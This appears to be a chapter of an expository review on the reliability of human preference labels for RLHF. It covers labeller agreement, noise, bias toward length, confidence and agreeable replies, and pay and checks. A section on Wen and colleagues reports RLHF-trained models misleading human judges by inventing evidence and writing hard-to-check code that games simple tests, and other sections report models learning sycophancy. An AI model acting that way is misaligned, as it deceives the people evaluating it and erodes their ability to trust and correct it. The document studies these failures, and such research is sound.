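Common rules of thumb treat a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable and one above 0.8 as strong. Most values in the table fall short. Caban points out that the most popular scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. Such thresholds make most sense when someone will rely on each individual label, as in a medical diagnosis. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels, so it can tolerate many errors, provided they are random.

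### If every disagreement were a mistake

How often would labellers have to be wrong to agree only 72% of the time? Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If labellers agree on 72% of pairs, then p, the probability that each one judges a pair correctly, is 0.83. Each labeller may therefore be wrong on only about a sixth of pairs, even though two labellers disagree on more than a quarter.

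Voting should correct many of these errors. If each labeller is right with probability p = 0.83, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 92%. The researchers had no answer key, so they could only compare the majority with a researcher's choice. If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the two should agree about 78% of the time, with both right in about 77% of cases (0.92 × 0.83) and both wrong in about 1%. Stiennon and colleagues compared them on the pairs that enough people had labelled, and found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

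Agreement would also be 72% if 44% of the pairs were so clear that everybody agreed, and the other 56% were toss-ups on which two people agree half the time. In that case, combining three labellers' votes would not help, because the majority choice on a toss-up would be as random as a single vote, and agreement with researchers would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the prediction for independent errors, so in this project, at least, most disagreement seems to have been the kind that voting removes.

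The independent-error model still can't be strictly true, because it gives every pair the same difficulty, while actual agreement ranged from 65% to 85%. On the subset with the most researcher labels, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Under the model, these rates lead to the odd conclusion that labellers were right 90% of the time and the researchers who had trained them only 84%. The difference could be due to chance, given the wide margins of error, but it shows why agreement with a researcher is not the same as accuracy.

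The model also doesn't account for discussion between labellers. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. To agree that often independently, each would have to be right 97% of the time. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or one may have persuaded the other. The model also fails if labellers share a bias, such as favouring the longer answer whatever its quality. They then agree more often while being wrong more often, and collecting more votes doesn't reveal the error.

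### Three psychiatrists

Experts can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

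| Criterion | Reliability of one psychiatrist's score | Reliability of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| All eight criteria pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 |

These are intraclass correlations. The pooled figure means only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from the psychiatrists and from measurement error. Averaging scores from more people raises reliability. The standard formula is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one score and k is the number of people. To reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent, a developer would need nine psychiatrists for the pooled scores and 32 for boundaries.

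Jafari and colleagues doubt that labellers' scores should be averaged. On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, C explained that an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, and the average of a 2 and a 4 matches neither psychiatrist's view.

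The psychiatrists' overall approaches differed too. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt somebody, B whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), by about a tenth of a point on average. They disagreed slightly more still about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

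These results do not show that the same psychiatrists would disagree as much when comparing answers. If one person scores every answer two points lower than another, their ratings look unreliable, but both would choose the same answer from any pair. This statistic penalises such gaps in level, and the gaps here were large, averaging 1.7 points between A and C on boundaries. The study's harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another.

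The rubric could also have reduced the disagreement about boundaries by stating whether an answer needs an explicit reminder that it comes from an AI, but whoever wrote the rubric would then have made that choice for the psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues make a similar objection to longer training sessions, after which agreement may measure how well a group conforms.

For simpler tasks, asking labellers better questions may be enough. Ziegler and colleagues found that even honest labellers struggled to be consistent when every summary had a different flaw, because they had to decide which flaw mattered most. They suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two labellers may disagree about which problem is worst, but each can usually confirm that the problem the other found is real.

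### The same person, twice

Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had rated one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people repeated their own marks 82% of the time, though on just five questions.

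If people match their own earlier choices 68% of the time, two people with identical preferences should match each other about as often. To find out how much disagreement reflects different preferences, a developer would need to measure both self-agreement and agreement between people on the same items. Most widely used datasets can't be used for this, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

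Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found two datasets that allow a partial test. PRISM contains scores from people in 75 countries who talked to various models. Among 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 (20%). In 44 of those cases the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by the likely cause:

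| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but must give a score | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
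| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is still forming | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people: 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed, so the 57% figure doesn't apply to human feedback in general. The researchers also assigned the categories from their own reading of each exchange, since nobody asked the participants why their scores had changed. A score out of 100 is also harder to repeat than a choice. Ziegler and colleagues stopped using ratings from 1 to 10 partly because scores drifted as the model's outputs changed, and because two good labellers could use the scale differently.

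The PluriHarms dataset contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Participants rated three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and in 17% of cases the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

Less consistent people also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, so it won't average out. A simpler explanation may be that people who give nearly every dangerous prompt 100 have little room to be inconsistent by this measure. That alone would make strict raters look more consistent, and removing less consistent raters would raise the average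 score even if their scores had been right.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that the inconsistent people were just inattentive. They reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear items reliably, and that it depended on the wording and the topic. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance. Another objection is that a more elaborate statistical model could account for the noise. They accept that such models exist, but argue that a missing preference and a preference that depends on context need different treatment. They also reject the objection that repeated measurements cost too much, because they think a small set of repeated items would already be informative.

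They concede that people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. They leave open how common empty preferences are in training data, and whether filtering them out would improve a reward model. Repeating questions also won't show when labellers interpret a question differently. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each will be consistent while answering a different question. The psychiatrists' views on boundaries are an example of this.

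### What noisy labels do to a model

Random errors mostly weaken the preferences a reward model learns without reversing them. Suppose people who judged carefully would prefer answer C to answer B 95% of the time, but labellers record the opposite choice in 17% of cases. C then wins 0.83 × 95% + 0.17 × 5%, or about 80% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.4. The developer needs more data to detect the smaller gap, and during reinforcement learning the penalty for drifting from the starting model becomes larger relative to it. Errors that all favour the same answer can change which one scores higher, and when they do, collecting more data with the same errors reinforces the wrong order.

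Labelling errors also make reward models look less accurate than they are. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers similar to those who produced their training data. If those labellers were right 84% of the time, as 72.6% agreement implies under the independent-error model, a reward model that always picked the better answer would still match only 84% of their choices. A score of 72.4% would then mean that the reward model picked the better answer about 83% of the time, roughly as often as a labeller.

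Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, trained models directly on comparisons that several people had labelled, using the combined vote for each pair in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Other models then compared the trained models' answers with those from older versions of GPT-4. Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 31.6% of the time on the AlpacaEval 2 test. Training with DPO raised its win rate to 39.5% when the data came from MultiPref but lowered it to 29.0% when the data came from HelpSteer2. Training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, lowered it to 12.3%.

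Huang and colleagues blame ambiguous labels for the collapse. This is plausible because SimPO does less to limit how far poor training data can change the model. However, the two datasets also differ in their prompts and outputs, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of noise. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise badly degraded reward models.

### More items or more labels?

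A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could have one person judge each of 3,000 pairs, or three people judge each of 1,000. Under the independent-error model, the single labels are right 83% of the time and the majority votes 92%. The information in a label that is right with probability p is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which is 0.44 for a single label and 0.72 for a majority of three. The 3,000 single labels therefore carry about as much information as 1,320 perfect labels, and the 1,000 majority votes about as much as 720.

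For training, it is usually better to label more pairs than to label the same pairs several times. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison for this reason, although they knew that a vote among labellers would be more reliable. This assumes that new pairs are easy to get, which is true when a model writes the answers. Repeated labels make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce.

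Repeated labels are especially useful in tests, because an error in a small test set can change which model appears to win. Ziegler and colleagues used a majority of three labellers for their final evaluations. Developers also need some repeated labels to measure agreement. Ziegler's team had five people answer 5% of the questions.

The same arithmetic helps explain why removing doubtful labels did not help in the second summarization project. Suppose a weak labeller agrees with a researcher only 65% of the time, and the researcher is right 83% of the time. The labeller is still right about 73% of the time, and each of their labels carries nearly half as much information as an average one. Discarding these labels therefore loses information unless the developer can replace them with better ones.

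Huang and colleagues had mixed results when they removed the least confident labels from MultiPref. On AlpacaEval 2, the DPO model's win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 36.1%. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult requests, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%.

### Weighting labellers by reliability

A developer can give more weight to labellers who seem reliable instead of removing labels. Huang and colleagues use a statistical method from 1979. It starts with a guess at the right choice for each pair, estimates from those guesses how often each labeller is right, uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle.

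Suppose one labeller, who is right 90% of the time, prefers answer A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, prefer B. A majority vote chooses B, but with no other evidence, A is four times as likely to be the better answer. The chance of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better.

The method drops a pair if a tie is the most likely verdict, then gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable labellers agree. If all labellers are equally reliable, a pair they agree on unanimously counts about 1.7 times as much as one they split 3–2. Even the most contested of these pairs keeps at least half its full weight.

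On MultiPref, this raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its Arena-Hard result from 43.7% to 46.6%. However, the Arena-Hard result for Qwen2.5 7B fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The Llama model's win rate rose more with SimPO on HelpSteer2, from 12.3% to 25.6%, but was still lower than before any training.

Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting or dropping labels. When Huang and colleagues kept the simple vote and changed only the training weights, the Llama model did slightly worse than with plain DPO on two of the three measures. The reliability estimates also turned many more pairs into ties, which the method excludes; on MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. So the method also filters the data, but it removes pairs based on several people's choices, while the confidence filter used labellers' own reports of how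 certain they were.

The results for HelpSteer2 need more caution, because the dataset doesn't identify its labellers. Huang and colleagues treated all the first labels as one person's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on. They found consistent differences between these groups of labels, but each group may include labels from many people.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes each pair has a true preference. It has no answer key, so it estimates a labeller's reliability from how well their choices fit the pattern of everyone else's. It would probably rate psychiatrist C as the least reliable of the three on boundaries, even though C was applying a stricter standard very consistently.

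### Keeping disagreement in the data

Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreement as a record of what people value. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and attributed less than a quarter of it to plain labelling errors. These findings support voting less than the summarization results did, perhaps because requests to a general assistant leave more room for taste than summaries do.

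The simplest way to use the disagreement is to train on the share of votes. If five labellers split 3–2, the developer can give the preferred answer a target of 60%:

loss = −0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest when d is 0.41, so the reward model learns to give the two answers similar scores. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as d grows, just as it would after a 5–0 vote. However, using vote shares requires several labels per pair, so the same budget covers fewer pairs.

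Even a vote share doesn't show who disagreed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing feedback to one winner can discard equally valid answers. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked three answers to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers.

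That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at this rate, at least two of the three answers would have had majority approval for 80% of prompts. So the result shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but not that different groups had different reasons, for which the participants' written explanations are better evidence. A reward model scores every answer, so a good second choice can still score well. But comparisons alone, unlike ratings, can't record that both answers were fine.

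Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their general approach before they start scoring, so that developers can keep the scores from each approach separate. The developer of a crisis hotline tool could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits that setting. Deciding which approach to favor is harder for the developer of a general-purpose assistant, because they don't know whether the next user is in crisis or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

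## What leads labellers to write or prefer the wrong answer?

High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, because labellers may all make the same mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers looked for factual errors in model answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64, which the researchers consider good. In a second round, the workers marked factual errors in 4% of ordinary answers, but the researchers found errors in 20% of a sample they carefully checked themselves. Workers who nearly always tick "no error" will agree most of the time, even if they miss most of the errors.

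To find a mistake that labellers share, a developer has to compare their labels with something more reliable, such as an answer key or a slower check by someone who knows the subject.

### Instructions that reward the wrong thing

Some errors originate in the developer's instructions to labellers. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it generated an answer saying there was no way to predict this accurately. The answer listed complications, such as the density of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. They suspect that such answers arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may then have preferred hedged answers even to simple questions, and the reward model learned that preference.

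This is only a suspicion. The team didn't test it by collecting rankings under different instructions, and wrote that the effects of instructions and interfaces on labels need more study. They attributed another failure to a gap in the data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered as if it were important and cited theories from unnamed experts. Few of the training prompts contained a false premise, so labellers rarely had a chance to reward an answer that rejected one.

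There is better evidence that the questions on a form affect the overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They marked answers down most for refusing a reasonable request, and much less for factual errors or misrepresenting the source text. A second group checked each answer against a list of errors before scoring it. This group's scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error on the list. A checklist can therefore make labellers take accuracy more seriously, but also give too much weight to minor faults on the list.

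### Shortcuts in checking

The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers who preferred accurate copies were following their instructions, which told them to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. For Reddit posts, the figures were 26 and 8.

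But the labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human-written summaries, 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Checking a copied sentence takes seconds because the labeller only has to find it in the source, while checking a paraphrase requires reading the source and comparing the meaning. Labellers who mainly checked for copying could therefore work quickly. The team was collecting labels continuously while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and it didn't notice the habit in time.

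Nobody watched the labellers work, so this explanation is an inference from the results. Some of the preference for copied news may have been justified, because Stiennon and colleagues later found that many human-written summaries in that dataset left out key points or added outside information. The 96% for Reddit posts is harder to defend. In the later project, better-supervised labellers preferred a feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own far less often, though that model wrote different summaries.

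The final evaluation couldn't reveal the problem, because labellers from the same vendor did it under the same instructions. A high win rate showed that the model had learned what these labellers liked. When the team started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, copying fell to 30% for news and 6% for Reddit, but the researchers found only 20 of 30 news summaries and 11 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate.

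### Confidence

A labeller who can't quickly check a claim may go by how it sounds. To test this, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models answer in a cautious or an assertive tone. The workers saw only the answers. The researchers then looked for errors in a sample themselves, since a change of tone might also change how often a model is wrong. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

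| Tone of the answers | Workers marked an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 answers at most, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between workers and researchers is far too large to be chance. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

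The workers were paying attention. In the first round, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and the workers scored it lower over 97% of the time. But they tended to mark these misplaced answers as factually wrong, although the answers were no less accurate than usual. The researchers think that workers form a general impression early and let it influence their judgement of specific faults.

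Lack of time probably contributed too. Workers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error, with little time to look anything up.

Workers also gave assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. That would be expected if preference training rewards confidence, but Llama 2 is only one model. OpenAI's instruction to reward humility may have been a reasonable correction for this bias, but taken too far.

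### Length

The workers in Hosking's study also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. A longer answer can say more, so length is not itself a fault, but training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the effect of answer length on reward models and RLHF with three datasets. One of them, WebGPT, contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. The preferred answers were only slightly more likely to be the longer ones, but the scores of a reward model trained on these comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with length. RLHF with this reward model then raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length from before and after RLHF, the gain in reward model scores was only 2% of the total gain. For the other two datasets,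 which took their preferences from Stack Exchange votes and from a model, the shares were 53% and 27%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length, with the highest score at 156 tokens. The resulting model beat the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. These win rates come from simulated judges built on OpenAI's models, which may favour longer answers. But the judges didn't just pick the longer text. When the researchers had the SFT model write eight answers and kept the longest, that answer won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-trained model. Training for length, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, seems to have also made the answers more descriptive.

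Correcting for length had mixed results. Balancing the WebGPT data so that labellers preferred the longer answer no more often than the shorter one removed the reward model's preference for length. But the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little else from the labels. One of the other changes to reward model training reduced the correlation between length and reward to 0.35, with accuracy at 62.5%.

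Changes to the reinforcement learning stage worked better on this dataset. Rescaling the reward model's scores cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated judges still preferred these answers to those from normal RLHF 49% of the time, so most of the extra length was evidently padding. On the other two datasets, the same change reduced length less, and the judges chose the answers less often. No method worked on all three datasets, and the answers were always longer than before RLHF.

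### Agreement with the user

Labellers may also favour answers that agree with the user. A model that learns to agree when it should object is called *sycophantic*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for features that predict which reply people chose in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. All else equal, people also preferred truthful replies, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

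But agreeing with the user is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each reply agreed with it. Its judgments matched human judgments on about 92% of the test cases. They used this method on Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts), and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by people in five countries.

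| | Anthropic, 2022 | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

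Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference is small, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. These results don't contradict Sharma and colleagues, because a feature can be one of the best predictors of people's choices and still predict them poorly.

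The results are less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred replies that supported their invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The preference there was 16.3 points when the stakes were high and 7.8 when they were low. A small average preference can also grow in training, as the preference for length did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model may learn to agree in general from cases where agreeing was right.

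How the data was collected may explain some of the differences. A Chatbot Arena voter picks the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment's participants took part in a study of people's values and may have been more detached in their judgments. But the prompts and replies also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the collection method. The researchers suggest using more representative labellers, and reweighting the data before training so that the model isn't rewarded for agreeing with users who need correcting.

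### Answers that labellers can't check

Careful labellers can still prefer a wrong answer if they lack the time or skill to find the error. Training then rewards answers that look correct, and the model may get better at producing them without getting better at the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

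In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges, 35 people from Upwork who were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

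The researchers trained two versions of the reading model with RLHF. One used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other used one based on people's judgements of similar arguments, made with no time limit. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated the students, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

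| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

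Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The second reading model's judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. Its reward model was trained on labels from people who were under no time pressure, so careful labelling didn't prevent the problem.

The arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF. Before it, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it defended one answer throughout and backed it with selected or invented evidence. In one example, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the judge wrote that these showed the answer was right. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their tests. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier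 model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the results. Most judges got worse at judging, including 76% of those who saw the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. As a check, the researchers also trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models became correct more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

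The time limits were severe, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement. Labellers also judged only whether an answer was right or wrong. A labeller who sees two answers side by side might notice that they conflict and look more closely.

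Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that collecting fresh on-policy comparisons won't always improve the data. If the latest model's errors are harder to spot, the new labels may be worse than the old ones.

### Working conditions

Labellers in paid work often have little time as well. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the Alphabet Workers Union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They had many kinds of jobs, including rating search results and moderating content as well as training language models. The survey went out through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The respondents reported the following:

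- 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said that it was often too short to do the task accurately.
- 86% said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.
- 83% received tasks they were not adequately trained for at least once a month, and 46% did so several times a week or more.
- 26% were not paid for training, and 53% were not paid for qualification tests.

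One worker, given a task estimated to take five minutes, said that anyone who took ten would be paid for only five. Under such a rule, labellers aren't paid for any extra time they spend looking up a doubtful claim. Another worker recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers needed about seven minutes just to compare two long answers.

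The report also describes a change in Google's policy in late 2024. Google had encouraged raters to pass an item on if they lacked the necessary expertise, but now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. The newer rule produces more labels, but the labeller may be unable to judge the part that matters most.

These are workers' accounts, and the survey didn't measure how accurate anybody's labels were. One fact checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Time pressure and poor training plausibly lead to more errors, especially by making labellers rely more on tone and length. A developer could measure the effect of time pressure by giving similar labellers the same items with different time limits and comparing their choices with an answer key. Wen and colleagues had an answer key but used only one time limit for each task.

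### Labellers who use chatbots

A labeller who is short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. That was a small experiment on one marketplace, so the figure may not apply to professional labellers at a data vendor.

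A demonstration written with a chatbot may well read better than what the labeller would have written alone. But a developer who buys demonstrations to teach a model something new may get text that another model could have produced for almost nothing, along with that model's mistakes. Two labellers who ask the same chatbot which output is better will often agree, so their agreement is not evidence of what people prefer. Using such tools openly, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 project did, is less of a problem because the researchers can take it into account.

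### Checks and pay

To find out who is working carelessly, a developer can compare labellers' choices with an expert's, or have labellers judge some pairs twice without telling them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two methods mathematically. They assume that a labeller judges a share q of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. For either check, the expected share of matching choices is:

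matches = (1 + c × q) / 2

The constant c measures how informative the check is. It would be 1 if careful labellers always matched, and 0 if they matched no more often than coin-tossers.

Suppose careful labellers match the expert on 72% of pairs, because many pairs are close calls. Someone who is careful only 80% of the time then matches on 67.6%. To tell these two people apart with a 5% risk of error either way, the expert would have to check about 1,200 pairs from each. Now suppose labellers are compared with their own earlier choices instead, and careful ones repeat those choices 99% of the time. The less careful labeller then repeats only 89.2%, and about 60 repeated pairs are enough. For three of the four public datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal expert would need to check 100 to 500 pairs per labeller, which is so many that the developer might as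 well have the expert do the labelling.

The advantage of repeated pairs depends on careful people being consistent. The ten people who repeated comparisons after three days matched their earlier choices only 68% of the time. If they were all careful, c would be 0.36, and the expert in the example would be the better check. A developer should therefore measure how consistent its best labellers are before using repeated pairs to judge the others.

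Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of tying pay to the results. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to labellers who pass the check often enough, while proportional pay rises with every match. Under either scheme, a careful labeller can lose money through bad luck, so labellers who dislike risk will want higher pay. The developer therefore gets less value than if it could observe effort directly. With proportional pay, this loss is inversely proportional to the number of pairs checked, so checking 400 pairs instead of 100 cuts it to a quarter. With a threshold bonus, the same increase cuts it only to about 44%, because a single match can decide whether a labeller gets the bonus.

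These results come from theory and simulations in which labellers know exactly how their pay depends on the check. Most of the US workers surveyed said their standards were unclear, and a bonus can't encourage careful work if labellers don't know how to earn it.

More basically, the model treats every bad label as a random guess. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will be consistent and collect full pay, and an expert would catch this only if they didn't share the preference. Paying for correct answers, where an answer key exists, gives labellers a reason to resist such habits, but it doesn't give them time or knowledge they lack. Wen and colleagues paid judges on a reading task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the judges still accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers produced after RLHF.

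Test questions with known answers can reveal shared errors if they contain the kinds of mistakes labellers are likely to miss. The misplaced answers in Hosking's study were easy to spot, and people who passed that test still missed most of the factual errors. A better test would pair a confident, well-written answer that contains a known error with a plainer one that is correct. Such pairs are expensive because whoever writes them must be certain of the facts, and the developer needs a steady supply so that labellers don't learn to recognize them.

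## How far do labellers' preferences match those of the intended users?

Test questions with known answers can catch a labeller who misses an error, but many comparisons between two model outputs have no known correct choice. Labellers make these choices on behalf of the people who will use the model, and even a careful labeller can choose differently from those people. Labellers see only the prompt, so they may misread what the user wanted. They may also differ from users in nationality, language or values. Even when a labeller picks the output the user would have picked, it may not be the one that serves the user best.

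### Guessing what the user wanted

InstructGPT's labellers had to infer each user's intention from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told them to reward an output that answered the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. The researchers also warned labellers that "football" might not mean American football.

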